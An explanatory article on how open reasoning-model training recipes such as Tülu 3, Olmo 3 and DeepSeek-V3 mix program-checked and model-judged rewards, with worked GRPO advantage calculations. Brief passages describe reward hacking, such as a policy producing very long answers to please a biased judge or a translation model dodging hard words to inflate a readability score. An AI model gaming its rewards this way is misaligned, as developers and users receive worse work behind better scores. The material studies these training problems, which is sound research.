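# How open reasoning-model recipes combine verifiable and model-judged rewards

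## What kinds of reward do these recipes use, and where in training do they enter?

A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in writing, often at length, before answering. Developers make one by putting a general-purpose language model through several further stages of training. In one of these stages, reinforcement learning (RL), the model's responses are scored, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A short program can score answers to contest mathematics problems, but it can't judge the quality of a short story, so developers usually have another language model do that. Many published recipes (the developers' accounts of the data, rewards and training stages they used) include both kinds of scoring, but they differ on which tasks each kind should cover.

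"Open" covers a wide range of disclosure. At the minimum, developers publish a technical report and the finished weights, the numbers that make up the model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI did with the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released far more with *Olmo 3*, including the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for every stage of a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. They reserve the term "fully open" for releases of that kind. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released about as much with *K2-Horizon* (2026), whose six models come with 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data and 17 code repositories. An outsider who has only weights and a report must rely on the developers' account of what a judge contributed. If the data and code are also available, the outsider could test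 that account by training again without the judge, given enough computing power.

### The stages of training

Pre-training uses nearly all of the computation. The model starts from random parameters and learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) over trillions of tokens of text. DeepSeek-AI counted 2.664 million GPU hours for pre-training DeepSeek-V3 and about 5,000 for post-training, the stages that turn the pre-trained model into a usable assistant. The pre-trained model, called the base model, is good at continuing text but does not reliably follow instructions, and nothing in its training has marked one answer as better than another.

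Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses, using the same next-token objective as pretraining. Developers often obtain the examples by rejection sampling, in which they sample many responses from a model and keep only those that pass a check.

Preference optimisation uses comparisons between responses to train a model. In its older form, RL from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of responses, then run RL against that model's scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The standard version keeps four models in memory at once. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs much less compute and memory because it trains directly on pairs of better and worse responses, without a separate reward model or an RL loop.

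In RL on reasoning tasks, the model being trained (the policy) again generates fresh responses, called rollouts, and each complete rollout receives a reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the DeepSeek and Olmo recipes use, then compares each rollout's reward with those of other rollouts for the same prompt.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes all these stages with one formula. Each token of a training response contributes the gradient of its log-probability (the direction to change the parameters to make that token more likely) multiplied by a coefficient. The stages differ in where the responses come from and in what sets the coefficient. The coefficient is always 1 in pre-training and SFT. In rejection sampling, it is 1 for a response that passed the check and 0 for one that failed. In RL, it depends on the reward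 and can be negative, which makes a response less likely. So a misjudgement in an SFT filter lets in a poor example or loses a good one, while the same misjudgement in RL can push the policy away from a good response.

The usual order is SFT, then preference optimisation in some recipes, then RL. Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version of Olmo 3, goes through all three. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lists SFT followed by RL as one of three common patterns in open-weight reasoning models. The other two are distillation, where a smaller model imitates a stronger one's written reasoning, and merging several models' parameters.

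Two recent recipes train separate models with RL and then combine them. For its largest model, the K2 Team ran RL first, on separate copies for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following combined with abstention. It then merged the copies' weights and finished with SFT. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek-AI trained specialists with SFT and RL, then had a single student model learn from more than ten of them. This last step replaced the mixed RL stage of the earlier pipeline.

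### Rewards that a program computes

A verifiable reward comes from a verifier, a program that checks whether a response is correct. The standard case is contest mathematics, where the policy is prompted to put its final answer in a marked box. The verifier compares the boxed answer with the stored one and returns, say, 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, the verifier runs the submitted code against unit tests, which are small cases with known correct outputs. Both checks evaluate only the outcome, so a faulty derivation that reaches the right number receives the same reward as a sound one.

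A program also computes the format reward, but it checks only the form of a response. A typical rule rewards the policy for enclosing its reasoning in a set pair of tags, whatever the reasoning contains. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward methods, cites the accuracy and format rules of DeepSeek-R1 as the typical example of predefined rules.

Terminology varies and can mislead. DeepSeek-AI calls its answer-checking rules a "rule-based reward model" although the method involves no learned model, and Wu notes that some writers use "verifier" for any reward model.

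Programs that check answers can reject a correct one because it is in a form the programmer did not foresee. *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) gives such false negatives as one reason developers have adopted models that assess correctness. Programs also fall short on tasks with no stored answer to compare against. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) puts commonsense reasoning and ethical deliberation in this group.

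The distinction between program checks and model judgments is also less clear than the definitions suggest. When Ettinger and colleagues filtered Python solutions for the SFT data of Olmo 3, they ran the code against test cases that GPT-4.1, a commercial language model, had written, so the standard of correctness came from a model even though the execution was mechanical.

### Rewards that a model computes

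An answer-matching model takes a question, a reference answer and a response, and judges whether the response agrees with the reference. Suppose a physics question asks what happens to the period of a pendulum when its length doubles. If the reference answer is "it increases by a factor of √2" and the response is "each swing takes about 41 per cent longer", the two agree, but a program that compares strings would mark the response wrong. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes verifiers of this type that receive the prompt, a reference answer and only the final step of the response. Their reward can be binary or graded.

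A short story has no reference answer, so one option is to use a preference reward model, which learns from comparisons between responses and gives any new response a numerical score. It is typically a language model with an extra output for the score, and its training usually follows the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. If story A scores *a* and story B scores *b*, the predicted probability that a reader prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)). Because only the difference between the scores matters, a score of 3 has no meaning by itself, and adding 10 to every score would not change any prediction.

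A judge model is a general language model prompted to score a response out of ten or choose the better of two. A generative reward model writes out its assessment before giving a score or verdict. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek-AI dropped numerical reward models on tasks that are hard to verify and used the policy itself as the generative reward model, guided by a rubric (a written list of criteria).

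All of these produce model-judged rewards, but the model does two different jobs. In the pendulum case, the dataset supplies the correct answer and the model only has to recognise it when it is worded differently. The model's errors are factual, so a person with the reference answer can find them. In the story case, the model's opinion *is* the standard, and an auditor can check it only against other opinions. A recipe that uses a language model to judge a hundred thousand physics answers and a few thousand stories would therefore rely mostly on reference answers, though a count of judge calls might suggest that it relies mostly on the model's opinion.

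### Where a model's judgement can enter

A model's judgements can shape the outcome long before RL begins, because developers can use a model to sort candidate prompts by subject, difficulty or clarity. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues classified prompts by topic, then removed or cut back those that did not suit the model, such as requests for images and an excess of prompts that were only greetings. They report, from informal inspection, that this improved the model's behaviour.

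Rewards also enter through the selection of training examples, especially for SFT. The K2 Team used an unusually elaborate procedure for *K2-Horizon*. A solver model attempted 168,990 tasks and solved 54.1 per cent of them. The team then reran the failures with an "advisor", a second language model that could read the reference solution and hidden tests and interrupt the solver with hints, but was not allowed to reveal the private material. After these reruns, the share of solved tasks rose to 73.0 per cent. The benchmark's verifier alone decided whether a solution was correct. Judge models then screened the transcripts for incoherence and leaks of the private material. The figures do not isolate the effect of the advisor's judgement, because the failed tasks also got extra attempts. The K2 Team also cautions that the figures count tasks with at least one success and are not a success rate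 per attempt. DeepSeek-AI used human annotators rather than a model to check the responses for creative writing, role-play and simple question answering in DeepSeek-V3's SFT data.

Preference pairs are a third place where judgments of quality can enter training, because someone or something has to decide which response is better. In Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, two earlier recipes from the Allen Institute, a judge model compared responses from a varied pool of models. Ettinger and colleagues didn't use a judge to choose between responses for Olmo 3 Think. They relied on the gap in ability between two models, taking the preferred response from a strong model and the rejected response from a much weaker one.

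The last place a model's judgement enters training is RL, where it becomes the reward for a rollout. Olmo 3 mixes verifiable rewards and judge scores in this stage. A judge needs to be more robust in RL than in data filtering. A filter for SFT examples or preference pairs scores a fixed set of responses, so its errors don't grow. In RL the policy keeps changing in response to the scores, so if the judge slightly favours long answers, the policy will soon produce very long ones. Reward hacking is a rise in reward that comes from such flaws rather than from better responses.

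### What a published recipe can establish

Developers write technical reports to describe a model, and seldom to measure how much one component contributed. Evidence about judged rewards therefore comes in three grades. The weakest is a statement that the developers used a judge for some task, which shows only that they did so. A stated reason for using the judge is stronger because it records what experienced people believed, though they may not have tested it. The strongest is an ablation, which alone shows what the recipe loses without the judge. The developers train with and without it, hold everything else fixed, and publish both results.

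The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, from December 2024, describes an early published recipe that combines rule-based and model-judged rewards. DeepSeek-AI used rules wherever a question allowed them, checking boxed answers for some mathematics problems and running test cases for LeetCode programming problems. Where the reference answer was free-form, a reward model decided whether the response matched it. The same reward model scored responses to questions with no definite answer, such as creative writing prompts, using only the question and the response. DeepSeek-AI built this model from SFT checkpoints of DeepSeek-V3. For open-ended questions, it also used DeepSeek-V3's own judgments, combined by voting, following the "constitutional" approach in which written principles guide the model's feedback.

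DeepSeek-AI describes rules as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation" but considers hard-coded feedback impractical for more general tasks. The reward model's training data included both each reward and the reasoning that led to it, which the company says helps to mitigate reward hacking in specific tasks.

DeepSeek-AI also tested DeepSeek-V3 as a judge on RewardBench, which measures whether a model picks the better of two responses. It scored 87.0, and 89.6 with a majority vote over six verdicts. The best versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same comparison scored 86.7 and 88.7. These scores suggest that DeepSeek-V3 was a competent judge by the standards of the time, but they don't measure how much the policy gained from its verdicts. DeepSeek-AI writes that the self-feedback significantly improved subjective evaluations, but gives no scores comparing training with and without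 it. The report's two open-ended benchmarks also use GPT-4-Turbo as their judge, so a gain there would partly reflect agreement between the two models' judgments.

DeepSeek-AI reports ablations for other parts of the recipe, but not for the reward model. To test the value of imitating R1's reasoning, it trained its older model DeepSeek-V2.5 with and without data from checkpoints that had learned from R1. With the data, the score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 74.6 to 83.2, but the average response also grew from 769 to 1,510 tokens.

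## How are several rewards combined in one training update?

For DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-AI used rules on some questions and a reward model on others, so each response had one main score. Many later recipes give each response several scores, such as for the answer, the format and staying in the user's language. The RL update needs a single number per response, so developers have to decide how to merge the scores. The same scores can push the policy in different directions depending on the method.

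### Routing, adding and gating

Routing gives each prompt one main reward source. A mathematics problem goes to a verifier and a request for a poem goes to a reward model, so training doesn't have to balance the two scores for the same response. In *Kimi k1.5* (2025), the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI used rules for verifiable problems and a trained model for problems with free-form reference answers. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI also routed among judged prompts, assigning each general query to either a safety or a helpfulness reward model.

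Rewards can be combined by adding a response's scores, often after multiplying each by a weight. DeepSeek-AI summed accuracy and format rewards with equal weight, and later added a reward for language consistency, measured as the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. When rewards are added, a high score on one can make up for a low score on another, so a wrong answer in perfect format still earns some reward.

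Gating limits that kind of compensation because a second score counts only if a first check passes. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study from NVIDIA, keeps the reward r_k if another reward, r_l, is at least a threshold *t*, and otherwise sets r_k to 0. If r_l measures correctness and r_k rewards brevity, a wrong answer can't earn anything by being short. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a recipe for models that diagnose unsafe behaviour by AI agents, has a stricter gate that sets all three rewards to 0 if the response lacks a substantive analysis section. Kimi k1.5's length reward is a partial gate, since a wrong answer can lose points for length but can't gain any for brevity.

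A recipe can use more than one of these methods. In the last RL stage of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-AI scored responses to some prompts with rules and to others with reward models, then added the language score to the reward in both cases.

### From rewards to advantages

GRPO converts the merged reward of each rollout into an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here G is the number of rollouts for one prompt (16 in DeepSeek-R1) and r_i is the total reward of rollout *i*. Subtracting the mean compares the rollout with the rest of its group. The standard deviation measures how far the G rewards typically lie from their mean, and dividing by it puts the advantages from every prompt on a common scale. The sign of the resulting advantage, A_i, determines whether the response becomes more or less likely. Wang and colleagues also use A_i in the coefficient with which they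 compare training stages. If all G rewards are equal, every advantage is zero.

This example uses invented rewards and the writer's own arithmetic. A model generates four rollouts for one prompt. Each rollout gets a correctness score of 0 or 1 and a language-consistency score between 0 and 1, and the developers add the two scores with equal weight.

| Group | Correctness | Language consistency | Total | GRPO advantage | Mean subtracted, no division |
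|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of four correct | 1 | 0.90 | 1.90 | 0.89 | 0.425 |
| | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.10 | 0.525 |
| | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.475 |
| | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.475 |
| All four correct | 1 | 0.90 | 1.90 | −1.73 | −0.075 |
| | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.58 | 0.025 |
| | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.58 | 0.025 |
| | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.58 | 0.025 |

When two of the four answers are wrong, the mean is 1.475 and the standard deviation is about 0.476. Correctness then has the largest effect on the advantages, and the correct response with some stray foreign words still has a positive advantage of 0.89.

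When all four answers are correct, the correctness scores cancel in the subtraction and only a difference of 0.10 in language consistency remains. The standard deviation falls to about 0.043, and dividing by it magnifies that difference. The response with the stray words now has an advantage of −1.73, larger in magnitude than any advantage in the mixed group. The update for this prompt therefore depends entirely on a secondary reward that the developers may have meant to have only a small effect. This should happen more often as the policy improves, because more prompts will have only correct answers.

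The last column follows the gradient in *Kimi k1.5*, which subtracts the mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. Without that division, the largest value in the all-correct group is a seventh of the largest in the mixed group, which is much closer to what one would expect from a minor reward.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues for dropping the division even with a single reward, because it makes some questions count for more than others. The variant without it is called Dr. GRPO. For a reward of 0 or 1 and a success rate *p*, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the weight that GRPO places on a small improvement as 1/√(p(1−p)). This is 2 when half the rollouts succeed and about 4.6 when 95 per cent do, whereas Dr. GRPO weights every prompt equally. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of RL for agents, shows that the division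 also amplifies noise on prompts where rewards hardly vary. This matters particularly for judged rewards. If the 0.10 in the example had come from a judge's inconsistency rather than a real difference in language, the advantage would still be −1.73.

Dropping the division can also cause problems. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to call external tools, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3. Over five runs, ordinary GRPO reached an average accuracy of 30.2 per cent and correct format in 76.3 per cent of responses. Without the division, accuracy was similar at 29.3 per cent, but correct format fell to 0. They suggest that removing the division makes training unstable, but the experiment doesn't show whether this was the cause or whether the format reward may have been too small. Division increases a minor reward's influence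 on prompts where the main reward is tied. Without it, the format reward could vary by only 1, while the correctness reward could vary by 6.

### What a published weight means

Suppose a recipe sends mathematics problems to a verifier and poems to a judge, which scores four poems for the same prompt 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Multiplying these scores by ten multiplies both their differences from the mean and their standard deviation by ten. GRPO divides the differences by the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same and a weight on the judge's scores has no effect. The number of prompts that developers send to each reward source matters much more. If developers do not divide by the standard deviation, multiplying the scores by ten gives the poems ten times as much influence on the update relative to the mathematics problems.

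When rewards are added, rescaling one of them can change which response scores higher. Suppose a correct answer gets 1 from the verifier and 0.2 from the judge, while a wrong answer gets 0 and 0.9. The correct answer leads by 1.2 to 0.9. If the judge's scores are multiplied by ten, the totals become 3 and 9, and training favours the wrong answer. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove that rescaling individual rewards can change the order of responses, with or without division by the standard deviation.

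They also derive the correlation between each reward and the final advantage. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is very large, this correlation equals the reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. A reward's influence therefore depends on its weight and on how much its score varies between rollouts. In the mixed group above, both weights are 1, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the correctness scores and about 0.043 for the language scores. A format reward that almost every rollout earns has hardly any influence on most prompts, even if its published weight is large.

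Published weights are hard to compare because some recipes apply them to raw rewards and others to normalized rewards. In its code-generation experiments, *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives a weight of 0.60 to passing every test and 0.30 to structural similarity with a reference program. The similarity weight multiplies a raw score whose spread changes from prompt to prompt. *AgentDoG 1.5* gives its three rewards weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, but applies them after scaling each reward to a standard deviation of 1 within its group. The same weight of 0.3 can therefore give a reward different influence in the two recipes.

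Even within one recipe, a reward's weight may not give it the priority the developers intended. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for keeping responses under 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn, and cutting its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often responses exceeded the limit. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

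Gating worked better. When only correct answers could earn the length reward, accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 50.2 to 53.3 per cent under GRPO, and from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent under the method Liu and colleagues propose. However, the share of responses over the length limit also rose, from 2.1 to 29.2 per cent under GRPO and from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent under their method. Changing the weight had more predictable effects with the gate. But a gate can't help in the all-correct group of the worked example, because every rollout passes it.

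### Normalising each reward before adding

MO-GRPO and GDPO both handle rewards with mismatched scales by computing a separate advantage for each reward, using that reward's own mean and standard deviation, and then adding the advantages. GDPO also normalises the sums across the whole training batch so that their size does not grow with the number of rewards.

Ichihara and colleagues tested this on translation, rewarding both accuracy and readability. With ordinary GRPO, the readability score of a Llama model translating into Japanese rose from 0.67 to 0.90, but its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually sometimes answered in English. A judge model preferred its output to the original model's in only 35.6 per cent of comparisons, compared with 68.8 per cent after training that normalised the rewards separately.

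A better reward closed most of the gap, though. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for non-Chinese output in the Chinese version of the experiment, the win rates were 71.5 per cent for GRPO and 74.0 per cent for MO-GRPO.

Liu and colleagues give a different reason for separate normalisation, which is that adding the rewards first discards information. With two rollouts, GRPO produces the same pair of advantages whether the better rollout earned one more reward than the other or two more. *BalCapRL* (2026), a recipe for image captioning, proves that responses with equal totals always get equal advantages, even when their individual rewards differ.

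Separate normalisation does not always recover the difference. Liu and colleagues give the example of three rollouts that score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on another. Each rollout's total is 1, so GRPO gives zero advantages, and they write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages. But the normalised scores for the two rewards are opposites, so at equal weights they also sum to zero for each rollout.

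In the tool-calling experiment, GDPO raised average accuracy from GRPO's 30.2 to 32.8 per cent and correct format from 76.3 to 80.7 per cent. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports a similar benefit for a model trained on a voting score and a measure of the model's own certainty. Adding the two rewards before normalising them lowered accuracy, and the certainty measure contributed roughly ten times as much to the gradient as the voting score.

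However, separate normalisation gives an odd result for the mixed group in the table (again the writer's own arithmetic). The correctness scores become 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the language scores become −1.73, 0.58, 0.58 and 0.58. The sums are about −0.73, 1.58, −0.42 and −0.42. A correct answer with a few foreign words ranks below both wrong answers, because the method inflates a small difference in language until it counts as much as correctness. Developers could avoid this by giving language a lower weight or by gating it on correctness. Gating changes the sums to about 1.89, 2.10, −2.00 and −2.00.

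Failed experiments described in *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a self-published book on RL with small computing budgets, support the same conclusion. Verma trained a search agent with five rewards, including answer accuracy, grounding in the retrieved text and cost. Four attempts to normalise the rewards separately all did worse than a single summed reward gated on correctness. Verma attributes this to correlation between the rewards: a thorough search tends to improve accuracy and grounding but also costs more, so the separate signals partly cancelled out. This is weak evidence because one run crashed, another ran out of memory, and Verma used his own variant of the method, not NVIDIA's.

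Hu and colleagues, who propose a rival method called CorrGRPO, ran a more careful comparison on code generation. Averaged over four benchmarks, GDPO and GRPO scored within 0.2 percentage points of each other for models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. At 7 billion, GDPO scored 48.9 per cent and GRPO 47.3 per cent. CorrGRPO scored highest at every size, with 51.5 per cent at 7 billion. It keeps GRPO's numerator, including the published weights, but replaces the variance under the square root in the denominator with the sum of the correlations between rewards. In the all-correct group of the worked example, only the language reward varies, so the denominator is 1 and the advantages are −0.075 and 0.025, the same as without division.

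Developers can also fix the scale of each reward before RL begins. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) combines rubric marks of 0 or 1 with scores from a reward model. Those scores have a larger range and would otherwise outweigh the marks, so the developers sampled responses from the SFT model, measured the mean and standard deviation of each reward, and kept those values throughout training. Ichihara and colleagues found that a fixed scale of this kind did nearly as well as MO-GRPO on translation, which suggests that choosing a sensible scale matters more than recalculating it for each group.

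Most of these comparisons use rewards that a program can compute, but Ichihara and colleagues also paired a preference reward model with a programmed score for matching the length of a reference text. The two conflict because the reward model tends to prefer long answers. GRPO raised a Qwen model's preference score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. With separate normalisation, the scores ended at 5.51 and 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues regard that as the right outcome for conflicting goals, although training produced almost no gain on either reward.

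## How did Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 divide the work between judges and verifiers?

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published Tülu 3 in November 2024 and Olmo 3 a year later, with data and code for both. In Tülu 3, a judge model rated responses for the preference data, and the RL rewards came only from programs. In Olmo 3 Think, no judge chose between responses for the preference data, but the RL reward included a judge's scores.

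The phrase "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) comes from the earlier recipe, *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), which used it for its last training stage. Nathan Lambert, who organised the project, recalls in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that the team coined it. The method is older than the name. *Tülu 3* describes RLVR as a simplified form of earlier techniques that used known answers to improve a model's reasoning, and it cites work that had already trained on correct answers in mathematics alone. *Tülu 3* extended the idea to precise instruction following and made it one stage of a general-purpose recipe.

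Tülu 3 wrote out steps before answering, but its responses in RL could not exceed 2,048 tokens, so it was not yet a reasoning model in the later sense. Lambert writes in the same Interconnects post that the institute reacted too slowly to reasoning models in 2025, given its similar work on Tülu 3.

### How a judge made Tülu 3's preference pairs

Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. After SFT, the team built preference pairs for DPO with a procedure adapted from UltraFeedback, an earlier preference dataset. For each prompt, they sampled one response from each of four models, picked at random from a pool of 22 outside models that ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o. For some prompts, one response came from Tülu 3's own SFT model, so that the pairs included text like the policy's own.

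GPT-4o then rated every response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The team averaged the four ratings, chose the response with the highest average as preferred, and picked the rejected response at random from those with lower averages. GPT-4o was also in the pool of models that generated responses, so it could rate its own.

Averaging the four scores lets one quality make up for another. A response that gets 5 for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness but 2 for instruction-following averages 4.25. It ranks above a response that gets 4 for all four, even though the second response followed instructions better.

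In one experiment, the team generated more than 66,000 pairs from prompts with checkable constraints, such as a required number of paragraphs, and used a program to check the preferred responses. Only about 26,000 met their constraints, so the program rejected roughly three in five of the responses that the judge had rated highest. For some of these prompts, the judge may have had no compliant response to choose from among the four.

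Training on the 26,000 verified pairs didn't help much. It raised the score on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, by only 1 point, and the average over all benchmarks fell slightly. Lambert and colleagues kept the unverified pairs in the final mix.

Another method worked better for constraints. GPT-4o rewrote a prompt to relax one of its constraints, and the response to the rewritten prompt became the rejected response for the original. For example, if the original asks for three paragraphs and the rewritten prompt allows any number, a five-paragraph answer fails the original. The pairs need no rating because the way they are built determines which response is worse. They clearly raised IFEval scores and barely lowered the average score. The final 8B mix has 19,890 of them among 271,409 pairs, while the 70B mix has none.

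Tülu 3 also compared five judges by having each label the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and responses, then running DPO on each set of labels. The resulting models averaged 57.3 with GPT-4o as judge, 57.2 with Llama 3.1 405B, 57.0 with GPT-4 Turbo, 56.9 with GPT-4o mini and 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B. The scores were close enough that any of these judges would have done about as well, and the team chose GPT-4o for its ease of use, lower cost and fast batch processing. The experiment does not show how much having a judge helps, because that would need a comparison with pairs labelled in some other way, such as at random or by length.

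The team also chose DPO for training on the preferences because it needed less compute. For comparison, they fitted a preference reward model to one of their mixes and ran RL against it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm they later used for verifiable rewards. PPO's average score was slightly below DPO's, and it took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about 4 hours on one. Lambert and colleagues did not tune the reward model and think PPO could have done better with more effort, so the comparison tells us more about compute than about quality.

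The final recipe left out two other uses of model judgement. In one, the policy generated pairs of answers to maths problems during training, and a reward model chose between them. This brought little or no improvement on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and lowered the score on MATH, a set of competition problems. The other was rejection sampling, in which a reward model or judge ranked several responses and kept the best for SFT, but the gains were minimal for the computation required. Lambert and colleagues observed that publicly available models are not always good at picking the best response, and that the method needs a strong judge.

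### What Tülu 3's verifiers checked

The RL stage used 29,946 prompts, about a ninth of the number of preference pairs in the 8B mix. They fall into three groups:

| Source | Prompts | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K training set | 7,473 | The last number in the response equals the stored answer |
| MATH training set | 7,500 | The extracted answer equals the stored answer |
| Instructions with added constraints | 14,973 | The response satisfies the constraint, using a separate function for each type |

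For MATH, the program tries three ways of finding the final answer because models often ignored the requested format. In the team's evaluations, this raised some scores by up to 10 points compared with looking for a single format. In RL, a stricter program would have withheld the reward from many correct answers.

The instruction-following prompts combine ordinary requests with constraints from IFEval's list. If a prompt asks for an essay about rivers with a set number of paragraphs, a program can count the paragraphs, but it does not check whether the essay is accurate or even about rivers.

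A correct response earns 10 and any other earns 0. If *v* is this reward, training maximises the average of

*v*(prompt, response) − β × KL

where KL measures how far the policy has moved from the model at the start of RL, and β sets the price of moving. A response that reaches the length limit without ending also incurs a penalty of 10.

Lambert and colleagues chose a reward of 10 for a correct answer after pilot experiments and did not tune it further. Because their version of PPO divides advantages by their standard deviation, the reward's size matters mainly relative to β, the KL penalty coefficient, and this ratio determines how much drift a correct answer can offset. At the β of 0.05 used for the final 8B model, one correct answer offsets 200 units of KL.

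### The reward model that remained

Replacing the reward model with a program leaves PPO with three models instead of the usual four: the policy, a frozen copy of the starting model, and a value model. The value model estimates, at each token, how much reward the finished response will earn. PPO compares the actual reward with this estimate, so it reinforces a correct answer more strongly on a hard problem, where the estimate was low, than on an easy one.

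The team initialised the value model with the parameters of a reward model trained on the preference pairs, then trained the value model to predict the verified reward. The judge's ratings therefore influenced the RL stage through the value model's initial parameters, but they never entered the reward.

Tülu 3 compared starting the value model from a reward model with starting it from the DPO model, using six values of β on GSM8K. Starting from the reward model gave the highest GSM8K score and higher average scores across all benchmarks.

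Lambert and colleagues also tested whether to add the reward model's score to the verified reward, again using GSM8K and six values of β. The verified reward alone did better on GSM8K. Adding the score made results noisier, especially the averages across benchmarks. They plot these results without giving numbers and, in the heading for this finding, advise against using the reward model's scores.

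The advice is broader than the experiment. GSM8K is close to ideal for a verifier, since each problem has a single number as its answer and the program can almost always recognise it. A preference score adds little information about correctness there, and it can reward a persuasive wrong answer. The experiment did not include prompts such as requests for travel advice, where a verifier could not check the response and the preference score might be the only signal available.

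The report shows that the simplest way of combining the rewards did worse than not combining them on a task that a program could already check. It doesn't establish whether the problem was the scores themselves or how the team combined them, and it describes no adjustment for the scale or spread of the reward model's scores.

### What each stage added to the scores

The scores below are for the SFT model, the DPO model and the final model after RL. In AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, a language model compares each response with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and the score is corrected for response length. The 405B evaluation used some different settings and a slightly different list of benchmarks, so its averages can't be compared with those of the smaller models.

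| Model | Stage | Average | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | SFT | 60.6 | 76.2 | 31.5 | 72.8 | 12.4 | 93.1 |
| | DPO | 64.7 | 84.3 | 42.0 | 81.1 | 33.5 | 87.2 |
| | RL | 65.1 | 87.6 | 43.7 | 82.4 | 34.5 | 85.5 |
| 70B | SFT | 72.6 | 91.1 | 53.7 | 82.1 | 26.3 | 94.4 |
| | DPO | 76.2 | 93.5 | 62.3 | 82.6 | 49.6 | 89.0 |
| | RL | 76.2 | 93.5 | 63.0 | 83.2 | 49.8 | 88.3 |
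| 405B | SFT | 77.5 | 93.6 | 63.4 | 82.4 | 30.4 | 87.7 |
| | DPO | 79.6 | 94.2 | 59.9 | 85.0 | 49.8 | 85.5 |
| | RL | 80.7 | 95.5 | 67.3 | 86.0 | 51.4 | 86.7 |

At 8B and 70B, most of the improvement after SFT came from DPO, the stage that used a judge. DPO raised the 8B average by 4.1 points, and RL raised it by another 0.4. Five 8B SFT runs that differed only in their random seed had averages between 59.8 and 60.1. RL's gain in the average is only slightly larger than that 0.3-point range, so it may be due to chance, but its 3.3-point gain on GSM8K is less likely to be.

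This comparison is not a fair test of judges against verifiers. DPO covered many more kinds of prompt than RL and had nine times as many examples. It also came first, so RL could only improve on what DPO had left. DPO's largest gains were on AlpacaEval 2, which is also scored by a language model, so some of that gain may reflect preferences shared by the model that judged the training data and the model that scores the benchmark.

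The 405B model is the exception. DPO lowered its MATH score by 3.5 points, and RL then raised it by 7.4. The team used only MATH prompts for RL, dropping the GSM8K prompts because the model's scores were already near the ceiling and the instruction prompts because they had not helped much in early runs. The MATH score rose by more than 5 points within 25 steps. The team stopped after 75 steps for lack of computing time, before the gains had levelled off.

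The smaller models' results also call for caution. The team saved checkpoints throughout RL and chose the final 8B model by its performance on MATH and IFEval, two of the benchmarks that show a gain. To check for overfitting, they kept a second set of benchmarks they did not look at during development.

On one of these, DeepMind Mathematics, the verified stage (RL) improved the 8B model more than the judged stage (DPO) did. DPO raised the score on this unseen benchmark by only 0.7 points, from 32.3 to 33.0, and RL then raised it to 35.4. On MATH, DPO had added 10.5 points and RL 1.7. The difference on DeepMind Mathematics did not hold at 70B, where scores stayed between 49.4 and 49.8 throughout. Lambert and colleagues think formatting is partly to blame, since their models tended to write answers in MATH's notation even when the new benchmark did not ask for it, and the answer-extraction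 program then failed.

Instruction following shows more clearly what a verifier can miss. The team wrote 52 constraints that were not in IFEval, such as using an emoji at the end of every sentence. The final 8B model scored 82.4 on IFEval, where RL had added 1.3 points, and 24.3 on the new constraints, where RL had added 0.4. Other companies' models showed a similar gap, and Lambert and colleagues suspect that models that do well on IFEval have learned its particular constraints more than the general skill.

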